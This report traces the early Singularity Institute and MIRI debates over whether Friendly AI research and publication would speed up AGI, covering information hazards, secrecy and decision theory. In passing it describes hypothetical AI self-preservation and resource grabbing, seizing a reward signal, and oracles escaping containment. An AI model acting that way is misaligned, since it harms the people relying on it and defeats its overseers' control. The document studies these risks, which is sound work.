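# Early worries that Friendly AI research would itself speed up the development of AGI

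## What was Friendly AI research, and who did it?

Friendly AI research was an early attempt to work out how to build a machine more intelligent than people that would still act for their benefit. It began around 2000 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Researchers now call similar work AI alignment. Some of the institute's staff and closest readers worried that whatever they learned about building a safe machine might help somebody else build an unsafe one sooner. This worry has no settled name, so this report uses "the acceleration concern".

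### The institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's own history, the founders originally wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In an early announcement, probably from the first months of 2001 and preserved as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the Singularity Institute declared that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". It would do so by designing and teaching a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would grow into the first AI beyond the human level.

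The term "Singularity" came from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had found that he could not write convincingly about a future containing minds greater than human. He compared that future to a black hole, because an outside observer cannot see past a black hole's horizon.

MIRI dates the change of aim to the years 2000 to 2003, when Yudkowsky came to think that giving such a machine humane values would be a problem in its own right. Documents from the time suggest a more gradual change. The tax-exemption announcement already listed Friendly AI among the institute's subjects, and mentioned that the institute was starting to promote the idea to other AI projects. For a while, then, the institute meant to build the AI itself, with Friendliness as part of the design. By 2007 the emphasis had moved. Ronald Bailey, a science reporter who attended the institute's second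 Singularity Summit, described the institute's chief goal as making sure that whatever smarter-than-human AI eventually appeared would be friendly to humans. But Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, also wrote of the institute's efforts to create a friendly AI first, so it still aimed to build one, at least as a visitor understood it.

Very few people did the research. From 2000 to 2004 Yudkowsky was the whole institute, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, and by 2006 most of its effort was going into outreach, through the annual Summit and the blog posts by Yudkowsky that led to the community site LessWrong. Marcello Herreshoff worked with him on part of the research he did between 2003 and 2009, and Peter de Blanc and Nick Hay joined for the summer of 2006. In March 2010 the institute held a workshop on decision theory, the study of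 how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. The workshop led to a mailing list, where people outside the institute, such as Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, made most of the progress. Even at the end of 2013, Yudkowsky was the only researcher among MIRI's five full-time staff.

Published output was correspondingly small. In its review, MIRI counted a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers for the years up to 2012. It also claimed that, if unpublished work was included, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those years than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013, but outsiders had no way to check this.

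Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name so that the public would not confuse the two. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January, and added that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. Around the same time, the institute turned towards mathematical research under Luke Muehlhauser, whom Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists as executive director from 2011 to 2015. MIRI now campaigns for a halt to AI development, a policy its founder saw little value in in 2001.

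### What the group was afraid of

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI able to do most of the intellectual tasks that humans can. A spam filter, by contrast, is a narrow AI, which does only one job. In the 2000s few researchers worked on AGI, and their prototypes were modest. IBM's Joshua Blue, one of the projects shown at the 2007 Summit, aimed at the abilities of a three-year-old. Writers on the subject distinguish a system's capabilities, meaning what it can do, from whether it does what people want.

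The Singularity Institute did not expect AGI to stay at the human level for long. The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the runaway result an "intelligence explosion". The phrase is still in use, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 paper published by the research group Forethought, starts from Good's passage. To illustrate the speeds he had in mind, Yudkowsky told the 2007 audience that a mind running a million times faster than a brain would get through a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

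This expectation led Yudkowsky, in his book-length treatise of June 2001, to rule out any safety measure that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. He thought such a measure might work very well at first but would then fail completely. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could hold the AI in check by force, which left getting its goals right as the remaining approach.

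In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The definition covers such systems however advanced they become. It concerns behaviour, so an AI could qualify without anything like human warmth. Yudkowsky admitted that twenty futurists asked to describe friendly behaviour would give twenty answers. He wanted the AI to work out the right act in each situation from an understanding of what its makers intended, rather than from a list written by programmers. Ideally, it would act well even where its makers had made a mistake.

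An unfriendly AI ("UFAI" in older sources) is an AGI about as powerful as a Friendly AI, but whose goals nobody made safe. It could be dangerous without hating anyone. Yudkowsky discussed a scenario sceptics often raised, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the Solar System into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. He took this as a reason to give the AI a full grasp of human judgement, not as evidence that the project was hopeless. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a more general argument at the 2007 Summit. He expected self-improving AIs to tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal, and this would put them in competition with humans.

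Whole brain emulation ("WBE" in the sources) was another conceivable route to machine intelligence. It means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer, so nobody would need to understand thought well enough to program it. Nobody had come near this. The closest thing at the 2007 Summit was CCortex, a planned simulation of the human cortex with 20 billion neurons, which modeled the cortex in general rather than copying a particular person's. People around the institute saw some appeal in emulation, because a copied human would have human values and might help with the Friendly AI problem at high speed. They also saw a danger, because someone might learn enough from half-finished brain research to build a brain-like AI without those values.

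### A problem from the research itself

One concrete problem in Friendly AI research was stable self-improvement. A self-modifying AI should not rewrite its own code unless it is very confident that the rewrite preserves the properties its makers wanted, above all its goals. If each rewrite changes those goals slightly, an AI that started out Friendly may not be Friendly after a thousand rewrites.

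The obvious approach is to demand proof. Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove, within some formal system of mathematics, that the action is safe. It considers replacing itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same formal system. The AI cannot check each of the successor's future actions in advance, since the successor is meant to find actions the AI would not have thought of. Instead, it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

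A theorem of mathematical logic prevents the AI from proving this guarantee in general. If P is the statement that some action is safe, the guarantee has the form "if the system proves P, then P is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove a sentence of this form only when it can prove P. The AI can therefore guarantee the safety of only those successor actions that it could have proved safe on its own. It could approve a successor that relied on a weaker formal system, but then each generation would have less mathematics to reason with than the one before.

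Researchers at the institute called this the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked on it in the summer of 2009 and published a paper about it in 2013. Related work concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to compute. Neither subject looks dangerous. MIRI observed that outsiders could work on many such problems as plain mathematics or computer science, without mentioning Friendly AI. It also said it had found earlier related research for every open problem Yudkowsky had described. The earlier research on stable self-improvement was by Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI scientist interested in building programs that improve themselves.

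### Racing on one side only

The institute's staff thought that stopping AI altogether was unworkable. Yudkowsky's treatise listed both regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged) with a minus sign. After the 2007 Summit, Bailey, a sympathetic outsider, argued that it seemed unlikely anyone could permanently stop people from building an AI in secret, so the best hope was for a friendly one to come first.

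Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, gave the strategy of differential intellectual progress its name in their 2012 survey "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They defined it as prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it. The strategy aims to change the order in which developments arrive, even if nobody can stop the race to AGI. Donors can follow it when they choose which research to fund, and students when they choose a thesis, without a ban or an agreement among rivals. An encyclopedia-style entry on the Alignment Forum, *Differential intellectual progress*, applies the idea to AI. It argues that most progress in the field raises the risk because most AGI research adds to what the systems can do and little of it adds to their safety.

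The strategy concerns what researchers should work on. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, supplied the vocabulary for the separate question of whether they should publish what they find. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables some agent to cause it. Three of the types he listed matter most for AI research. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard can arise from a general idea without the details. The idea of using fission for a bomb may be all the guidance a capable physicist needs, and a demonstration that the bomb works also provides guidance. An attention hazard can arise even from public facts, when someone points out the few that are especially potent and saves others the search.

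Bostrom's discussion of military research comes closest to the institute's predicament. A country invents a weapon for its own defence, the design leaks, and the country then faces the same weapon in enemy hands. If secrets always leak after about one generation of weapons, faster research doesn't increase the country's lead, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. Bostrom suggested that a leader in that position may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The analogy with AI is imperfect because Bostrom's country has an enemy, whereas the builders of an unfriendly AI could be well-meaning people who had not understood the problem.

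Bostrom left open how common or serious such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, and he did not conclude that people should keep quiet. He warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because secrecy attracts interest. He allowed that studying a danger such as human extinction could do more harm than good, because a person who gets a good idea will be tempted to share it. He believed that such study reduces risk on balance, though he described this as something "one likes to believe".

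Differential intellectual progress rests on the assumption that researchers can advance safety knowledge without advancing capabilities equally. This assumption matters because, according to the Alignment Forum entry, a Friendly AI requires both a theory of AGI and a theory of Friendliness, while AGI research alone might produce an unfriendly one. Suppose that AGI is thirty years away and that a theory of Friendliness, which other people are working on in parallel, is forty years away. Research that brings the theory of Friendliness fifteen years closer and AGI two years closer would make the theory ready three years before AGI. But some research may be hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work. A method that lets an AI rewrite itself without losing its goals would help anyone who wants to build a self-rewriting AI, whatever its goals. If the research brings both ten years closer,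 the theory of Friendliness still comes ten years too late, and unsafe AGI arrives in twenty years instead of thirty.

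## How could research on safety speed up AGI?

During a 2012 discussion of the Singularity Institute's strategy, a LessWrong reader who was unsure about giving the institute money asked how anyone could know that its work was not bringing AGI closer. The debates of those years suggest four ways this could happen. A theory of safe AI might contain general design ideas that anyone building AGI could reuse. Researchers who started on harmless problems might drift into dangerous ones. Results might leak from the small group meant to keep them secret. Interesting published work might attract people who cared little about safety to AGI research.

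### Shared foundations

According to a comment on *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry*, a 2010 LessWrong post, Anna Salamon once said that the institute had to "discover differential equations before anyone else has discovered algebra". Algebra stood for an AI clever enough to do dangerous things, and differential equations for one that would also behave predictably under the rules its makers gave it. The commenter thought the second kind would be much harder to write.

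The post proposed making AI an empirical science, closer to botany or cartography than to physics, with theories judged by their predictions. The commenter warned its author that if his ideas were right, he would be adding to public knowledge of algebra.

Another reader found Salamon's task absurd, arguing that nobody can discover differential equations without algebra, so the institute would have to discover both. In a corrected version of the remark, posted later in the thread, the institute had to get to differential equations before anyone *unconcerned with friendliness* got to algebra. That is possible, but it concedes the reader's point, because the institute would have to work out the algebra itself and then keep it away from careless people.

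Yudkowsky's views on design explain why a theory of safety would contain so much algebra. In October 2013 he and Muehlhauser discussed strategy with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic). In the published transcript (MIRI 2014), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to some AGI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and giving it results that would make its AI safe. In his view, the project would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start.

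A theory of Friendly AI built from first principles has to cover how a system forms beliefs, chooses actions and changes its own code. Only part of the theory concerns human values. A less careful builder could take the rest, put in whatever goal was convenient, and be partway to building an AGI.

Wei Dai saw the same difficulty in a proposal for "Oracle AI", a system that would only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, hoped that the first AGIs would be oracles. Dai replied that an oracle looked much closer to an unfriendly AI than to a Friendly one, because the ethics would still be missing. Once people knew how to build oracles, he argued, somebody would fail to contain one or would deliberately turn one into an AI that acted on its own initiative. Armstrong answered that he was not advocating building oracles but wanted to steer projects that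 would otherwise produce an unfriendly AI. He thought oracles might open a period when people knew superintelligence was possible and were still alive to take safety seriously.

Careless builders might also have had little interest in the institute's designs. In the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", a kluge being a clumsy assembly that happens to work. He compared Friendly AI to autopilot software, whose engineers choose an architecture that gives them guarantees about how the program will behave. Someone who only wants to solve a problem with little design effort chooses a very different architecture.

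People building AGI without Friendliness might still want some parts of a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky thought that pieces of a big conglomerate system could go into a Friendly AI, though Friendliness probably couldn't be added to the whole system afterwards. He was content, for example, to include a well-understood statistical vision program. Nothing obvious stops pieces of a Friendly AI from going into a conglomerate system, though some would be more useful than others. A better way of handling uncertainty could go into almost any system, but a solution to the Löbian obstacle helps a system that acts on mathematical proofs, which a conglomerate system would probably not do.

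Steinhardt and Amodei questioned the premise. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in a system's development they could add it. Building it in from the start would take the least technical work but far more effort to persuade the builders. Amodei asked Yudkowsky to imagine an AI built from eighty modules and say at what level the system's overall goals began to matter. If they matter only near the top, most of the design has little to do with safety, and a safety researcher has little reason to invent those parts.

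If safety has to be in the design from the beginning, then safety research and AGI research plausibly share foundations. The institute believed that safety did have to be built in this way, which made its research seem both necessary and risky. How much the research would help a rival depends on which kind of architecture reaches AGI first, and in 2013 nobody knew.

### From safe problems to unsafe ones

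One precaution is to publish only on the safe problems. Muehlhauser's list of strategic questions for the institute included which open problems were safe to discuss and which were potentially dangerous. In March 2012, Dai gave two reasons why people would have trouble acting on the answer.

His first point was that it is hard to judge in advance whether a problem is safe to work on, and hard to stop or slow down once research has momentum. He used himself as an example, saying he had come to suspect that decision theory was dangerous but was having trouble getting even himself to stop working on it. Elsewhere he admitted that part of him just wanted to see the puzzles solved as soon as possible.

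Another LessWrong commenter agreed that nobody could yet tell which AGI research was dangerous, but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that scientists can identify dangerous flu experiments because they already know a lot about the virus, while AGI researchers did not yet have comparable knowledge. Demanding that they first establish the safety of their work was like shouting at Dmitri Ivanovsky in 1892, when the study of viruses had barely begun, to leave viruses alone until he knew the work was safe. The comparison supports Dai's claim that nobody could yet separate the safe problems from the dangerous ones, but it gives no reason to think that the unsorted problems are harmless.

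Dai also argued that the problems are connected, so people who work on the ones that seem safe will naturally become interested in the rest. His example began with "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that a Friendly AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. To work out what somebody would want, a researcher needs to define what a preference is. Preferences show up in choices, so the definition leads to decision theory. Dai thought that solving decision theory required an understanding of logical uncertainty, which concerns how any reasoner should cope with limited computing time.

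The institute did not dispute this. Muehlhauser, who posted on LessWrong as lukeprog, published a timeline of early arguments about AI risk the same month in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog 2012). He replied to Dai that he, Yudkowsky and many others agreed with both points, and that he hoped to discuss them in more detail later in the series. Dai was puzzled and asked why, if people already knew about these slippery slopes, nobody had mentioned them when the group was deciding whether to publish papers on its decision theory. Dai himself had only put them into explicit form the day before.

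Researchers' interests plausibly drift in this way, and Dai's inability to stop is slight evidence that they do. The drift is harmful only if it leads to dangerous subjects, so the worry depends on whether the two at the end of Dai's path are dangerous.

### Would a better decision theory help to build an AGI?

Dai had himself proposed updateless decision theory, or UDT, on LessWrong in 2009. An ordinary agent updates its beliefs after an observation, then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An updateless agent instead uses the beliefs it had before the observation to choose the best policy, a rule that assigns an action to everything it might observe. It then takes the action the policy assigns to what it did observe.

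The two agents part company in cases like the following one. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid up on tails. Suppose that the coin lands tails. The ordinary agent updates on this, sees that paying can only cost it 100 dollars, and refuses. The updateless agent compares the two policies from the position before the toss:

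- Paying on tails is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 dollars on average.
- Refusing on tails is worth 0 dollars.

It therefore pays, even though it now knows that the coin has gone against it.

People seldom meet predictors this good, but a computer program might, because others can copy it, read its code and run it in advance. UDT treats the agent's decision as the output of a computation, and that output is the same in the machine that acts and in the predictor's simulation of it. To choose well, the agent has to reason about what would follow from each possible output before it has finished computing which one it will give. This requires reasoning under logical uncertainty.

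None of this would obviously help someone build a robot to stack shelves. One defender of the institute's research told Dai that most of the people involved seemed to regard decision theory as a very small part of AGI. Dai agreed that this was most likely true, but he had never heard a strong argument for it, despite raising the question on the decision theory mailing list. It did not seem crazy to him that the right decision theory and just a few other key technologies might be enough for AGI.

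Another commenter saw some merit in both positions. He considered decision theory central to machine intelligence in one sense, because machine intelligence is all about making decisions under uncertainty. But he thought the basics were simple, since the agent just maximises expected utility, and that most of the difficulty lay in doing so efficiently.

Dai answered with the example of AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It assumes unlimited computing power, so nobody could build it and efficiency is not an issue. Dai argued that it would still go badly wrong, largely because its decision theory is broken. For example, AIXI calculates from outside the world it acts in, so it cannot represent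 the possibility that one of its actions might destroy the machine doing the calculation.

The commenter mostly accepted this but thought that builders could get a long way before it caused them trouble. He mentioned machines that mine their own brains for materials, and the "wirehead" problem, in which a machine seizes control of its reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. He thought ordinary developers could leave these problems until there were smarter minds to work on them, and that only somebody worried about security would put them first.

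AIXI shows that a decision procedure can have faults that more computing power will not fix. But builders might still make something dangerous without UDT, because a machine might be able to outwit its makers and still be prone to seizing its own reward signal. If so, decision theory is mostly safety research, and publishing it does little to speed up AGI. However, the commenter also argued that if nobody solved these problems, the machines would not work and customers would not buy them. This supports Dai's case more than the commenter's own, because every builder wants to fix flaws that keep a product off the market, and whoever publishes a fix helps all of them.

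Neither side had evidence beyond its intuitions about what an AGI would need, and the later argument over whether the research was worth its risks depended partly on those intuitions. Logical uncertainty, at the end of Dai's path, looks more like a general-purpose tool.

### A bet on a digit of pi

Suppose an 80-cent ticket pays 10 dollars if the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is a 7. No computer could calculate that far. Most people would say the chance of a 7 is one in ten, which makes the ticket worth a dollar on average, so they would buy it.

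Their answer is sensible, but it breaks the ordinary rules of probability. Under those rules, a reasoner who is certain of some facts must be equally certain of everything that follows from them. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would give a 7 a probability of either 1 or 0, and value the ticket at either 10 dollars or nothing. This doesn't help a buyer who can't do the calculation, because the rules assume a reasoner with unlimited time to think.

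A theory of logical uncertainty would supply rules for reasoners without that time, such as how the buyer should change the estimate after a partial result. If a mathematician proved that the digit was odd, the chance of a 7 should rise from one in ten to one in five, since only five digits are odd.

Such a theory should also help a reasoner decide when to stop thinking. Suppose the buyer can pay to learn the digit before deciding whether to buy the ticket. If she knows the digit, she buys only when it is a 7, which happens one time in ten and earns her 9.20 dollars, or 92 cents on average. If she buys without knowing, she makes 20 cents on average. She should therefore pay at most the difference, 72 cents, for the calculation.

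Any system that reasons with limited time has to estimate some things that it could work out exactly with more time. The value of a chess position follows from the rules, but a chess program can't search every continuation, so it has to estimate the value and decide which lines to search further. A program that looks for proofs has to guess which statements are likely to be true before it tries to prove them. Systems face this problem whatever their goals are, so a good and practical theory of logical uncertainty would help an unfriendly AI as much as a Friendly one.

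Friendly AI researchers had their own reasons to want the theory, so they could not easily avoid the topic just because other people would find it useful. An AI that cannot prove that its successor is safe might still conclude that the successor is very probably safe, if it had a sound way to assign probabilities to statements it has not proved. An updateless agent needs something similar to work out the consequences of its own decision.

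How much an AGI builder would gain is less clear. Chess programs played very well for decades using rough estimates and no general theory. To speed up AGI development, a theory would have to work better than such shortcuts and run with the available computing power, and a mathematically satisfying theory may do neither. At least one LessWrong reader could not see why knowing the limits of one's own knowledge would be dangerous. It is plausible that the subject is useful in general, but nobody at the time had evidence that it would help someone build an AGI.

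### Leaks and publication

Even if the institute could recognise a dangerous result, it would have to keep it secret. Dai doubted that anyone could make all the researchers conscientious and security-conscious enough. Some would let results slip, and others would publish them on purpose, perhaps to build an academic reputation. Careful hiring would help only at the start, because once the first researchers published their safe results, people nobody had vetted would take an interest in the same areas.

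LessWrong readers had already argued about this in 2010, in the comments on *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry*. One commenter thought it sensible for the post's author not to publicise his AI work at all, and doubted that Yudkowsky and other responsible researchers had published all of their own insights. He advised the author to join the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute or a similar group, which he expected would share its insights only after a long probation and a commitment to stay for life. During the probation, he would look mainly for signs that a candidate might put scientific reputation ahead of the state of the world, the same weakness that worried Dai two years later.

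His opponent called this security through obscurity, because the group would hide its work and hope that it was on the right track and that nobody else would have the same ideas. He argued that if the discussion took place openly on LessWrong, readers could at least make sure that friendliness stayed central to it. He also thought friendliness was too important for the institute and its community to appoint themselves stewards of humanity.

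The advocate of secrecy replied that obscurity is a mistake when a well-tested public method exists, but that none existed for this problem. The nearest precedent he could find was the great military powers' effort to restrict certain scientific and technical knowledge during the Second World War and for decades afterward. For example, American firms needed government permission to export advanced computers and machine tools to the Soviet Union. The precedent is not very encouraging for a small charity, because governments could enforce their restrictions with laws and customs officers, while the institute had to rely on its researchers' goodwill.

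Readers also disagreed about how likely a sudden intelligence explosion was. One cited a figure of less than 1 percent, which he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson, and thought it an overreaction to treat a series of blog posts as too dangerous for the public. Another answered that even 0.1 percent would be too high for him to want public discussion of how to build an AI. (According to a third reader, Hanson doubted that he had ever given the figure.)

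The post's author complained that people who thought he was wrong treated him as a crackpot, while people who thought he might be right told him he was helping to destroy humanity. He replied that ideas spread slowly, that it would take a decade just to convince mainstream scientists, and that he had "only a good question, not an answer". This did not reassure one commenter, who believed that Yudkowsky thought nine geniuses in a basement might be enough to start an intelligence explosion, since so small a group would not need to wait for mainstream scientists to be convinced.

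Secrets leak, and academics want credit for their work. But a leak brings AGI closer only if the result is useful for building AGI and reaches a builder who understands it. The danger from leaks is therefore limited by how much safety research shares foundations with AGI development.

### Attention

Publication might also speed up AGI by changing what other people choose to work on. Dai expected that if the institute published UDT, academics would either ignore it or adopt it and forget the concern about AI risk that had led to it. In the second case, some later researcher would vaguely remember where the idea came from and try it to see whether it made an AI do something interesting. Dai thought publishing might do good if the institute could keep "ownership" of its ideas and use them to teach people about the risk. Otherwise, more people might go into decision theory simply because it was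 a fruitful source of technical results. Dai stressed that he was unsure of all this and claimed no special insight into how academia works.

MIRI was counting on the same attraction. In the 2013 conversation that MIRI published, Muehlhauser said that technical research drew the brightest people more easily than strategy research and got much more traction with academics. He wanted those people to think about the risks as well, so he was starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and inviting some of MIRI's workshop participants. Those who joined would discuss the risks as well as the mathematics, but someone who came across a paper in a journal would see only the mathematics.

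Warnings can also attract attention. The reader who saw no danger in logical uncertainty also remarked that Dai was well known outside LessWrong, so it might be risky for him to confirm in public that the subject was dangerous. This would be one of Bostrom's attention hazards, because outsiders could learn which papers to read from a respected researcher's alarm. This risk also made the question awkward to discuss, since people could not agree on which topics to avoid without naming them.

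Some of MIRI's research may have been less likely to speed up AGI because AI researchers neglected its topics. Steinhardt told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he disagreed that AI researchers widely recognised reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. If he was right, few of them would have looked for MIRI's results. But a persuasive paper could also change the most minds on a neglected topic.

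Attention is the hardest of the four routes to assess by argument alone. A student who discovers AI through a paper on decision theory might end up building AGI, or might go into safety research when she would otherwise have built AGI. She might also have gone into AI without the paper. To know whether publication sped up AGI in this way, someone would have to find out how many people it led toward building AGI, how many it led away, and what they did next.

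## What did the Singularity Institute keep secret, and on what grounds?

The Singularity Institute was fairly open at first. Yudkowsky's 2001 treatise publicly described in detail how to design a Friendly AI's goals, and the institute hoped other AI projects would adopt the idea. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky forecast in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would happen between 2003 and 2015. He put the chance that nanotechnology would wipe out humanity at 70 percent or more, and wanted people to rush to build Friendly AI first. If that forecast were right, delaying AGI would also be dangerous, so there would be less reason to worry about other AI projects speeding up by borrowing the institute's design ideas.

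It is harder to say when the institute began to hold ideas back. A clear sign comes from late 2009, when Anna Salamon invited people to come and work with the institute for a while. Fifteen LessWrong readers had spent the previous summer in a big house in Santa Clara, California, and she now wanted more visitors on a rolling basis. The institute would pay for their room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but would give them no other stipend. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, she began her list of sample projects with research on decision theory, anthropic inference and "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". (Anthropic inference is reasoning about what follows from the fact that one exists to observe anything.)

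The word "other" implies that decision theory was safe and that some work on the foundations of AI was dangerous. Salamon did not say how she distinguished the two. But she had a practical reason to do so, because she was recruiting widely and the institute needed work it could give to people it hardly knew. She complained that brilliant people had failed to get in touch because they doubted they were good enough, and told doubters to send an email anyway.

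### The basement

The institute also planned a much more exclusive group to build the AI. Around 2002, Yudkowsky wrote a document for people who wanted to become its programmers. Readers who discussed it under Salamon's invitation remembered several pages on how the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. People of lesser talent could compete for a limited number of ordinary programming jobs, or give money. Several readers said the document had left them thinking they could be of no use to the institute. Yudkowsky replied that it was meant for people who wanted to be "on the Final Programming Team of the End of the World", and that the institute had work for others.

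As these readers remembered it, the document justified a small team by the difficulty of the job. But a small team is also easier to keep secret, and by 2012 the idea of a small team had merged with that of a secret one. Replying to Wei Dai that March, Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky seemed "pretty set on only doing a basement-style FAI team", meaning a handful of carefully chosen people who would work out the theory and build the AI in private. Muehlhauser was still looking for alternatives, or at least adjustments, though he acknowledged that Yudkowsky might have thought about it longer and harder.

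In another LessWrong discussion, someone close to the institute said that if a credible team of this kind looked likely to form, he planned to monitor and influence its membership, its culture and the information that reached it. He wanted researchers who were ready to reconsider their work as well as to make progress. His plan would have created some secrecy within the team, since at least one person would decide what the researchers saw.

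The plan to build the AI had opponents early on. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a look back by one of them, quotes his 2004 suggestion that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring ways to make humans more intelligent. This advice would have removed much of the need for secrecy, though that was not his complaint, because an organisation that only warns people about AI has few designs to protect from competitors hoping to build the first AGI.

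By 2012 the institute was no longer following the basement plan very strictly. Dai pointed out that it had started to support research associates, who were allowed and even encouraged to publish openly, and that it was promoting public research in other ways, such as publishing a list of open problems. He could not see how this fitted with the slippery slopes that Muehlhauser had just acknowledged. Muehlhauser answered that open research had benefits as well as drawbacks.

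Another participant tried to reconcile the two by proposing that the institute encourage open research first and stop at some point, when a closed project would take over. He thought an open project would develop the theory faster, but would clearly be a bad idea towards the end, when somebody was close to building the AI. A closed project started from nothing would probably never get off the ground. The open stage would produce enough background theory to persuade very talented young mathematicians to join the closed project, and would show when people understood the problem well enough to start it. He called the current state of the theory "nil", so he believed the time to stop had not yet come.

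Someone objected that the institute could not simply stop open research when it was ready to begin the closed project. By then there would be a community of outside researchers with its own interests, and the institute might have little influence over it. If safe problems led people to dangerous ones, the institute would have to stop encouraging open research well before the closed project began. How early would depend mainly on the size of the community, how strongly the problems attracted people to further work, and how much influence the institute had. The state of the theory would be one consideration among many. I find this objection persuasive as far as it goes, because a research field does not end when its founders start working in secret.

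### Which problems were safe to name

An institute with a closed team at its centre still has to tell potential recruits something about the work. In *Open Problems*, a LessWrong post about how to attract them, the author complained that even people who could work on Friendly AI often had no clear picture of the unsolved problems. He wanted to define each problem clearly and publicly so that intelligent people who might solve it would notice it. His first example was Albert Einstein, whose 1905 papers answered three questions he had found in a book by the mathematician Henri Poincaré.

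A commenter asked whether answering the questions on the finished list would let someone build a Friendly AI. Publishing such a list seemed to him incompatible with the institute's "traditional more secretive approach", since the Manhattan Project would surely never have published the equivalent for a nuclear bomb. If the institute had changed its strategy, he wanted to know which arguments had changed people's minds. The author replied that he hoped to publish only definitions that reduced existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

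The commenter found this defensive. He said he had only recently begun to suspect that innocuous-looking advances could be dangerous and that Yudkowsky's secrecy might be a good idea after all, so he was surprised that the institute was apparently giving it up. The author apologised for his brevity and said that he had no more substantive answers yet and knew of no change in strategy. The institute was apparently moving towards publication without having decided whether to abandon secrecy.

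Muehlhauser put the question on the institute's agenda. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), posted on 1 April 2012, the day after his timeline of early arguments, listed strategic questions he wanted answered, such as how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race and how to make sure a Friendly AI team stayed altruistic. The third question was which open problems were safe to discuss. Muehlhauser cited Bostrom's paper on information hazards and asked specifically about decision theories, which Salamon had called non-dangerous in 2009. Another question was how much a Friendly AI team would have to spend on security.

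His other examples were acausal trade and strategic questions about government intervention. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, where each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Discussing government intervention would not obviously help anyone write an AGI, so Muehlhauser was probably worried about more than speeding up AGI, and the institute may have kept some things quiet for unrelated reasons.

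Two months later he proposed a way to explain the institute's technical research agenda. People who became convinced that Friendly AI mattered usually asked about the agenda first, and the institute had not explained much of it. In *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, Muehlhauser (2012) suggested that Yudkowsky spend a month writing about the problems on LessWrong, and that a team of perhaps ten then turn his posts into an academic document. Muehlhauser estimated that this would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and 40,000 dollars for other contributors.

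The document would leave a lot out, because Muehlhauser thought that much of the agenda should stay secret for the same reasons one might keep secret "the DNA for a synthesized supervirus". That comparison is too strong. A virus's genome, Bostrom's example of a data hazard, is close to a set of instructions, while a research agenda consists mostly of unanswered questions. The Manhattan Project comparison fits better, because a good list of questions can save a competitor time even if it contains none of the answers.

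Muehlhauser did name five problems that he considered safe to explain:

- a version of Solomonoff induction that uses second-order logic, a more expressive kind of logic than the standard one
- a "non-Cartesian" version of Solomonoff induction
- a way to derive a utility function, which scores outcomes by how desirable they are, from realistic psychological models of human decisions
- formal accounts of what people would value after further thought
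- economic models of self-improving systems, for example of how fast they would improve

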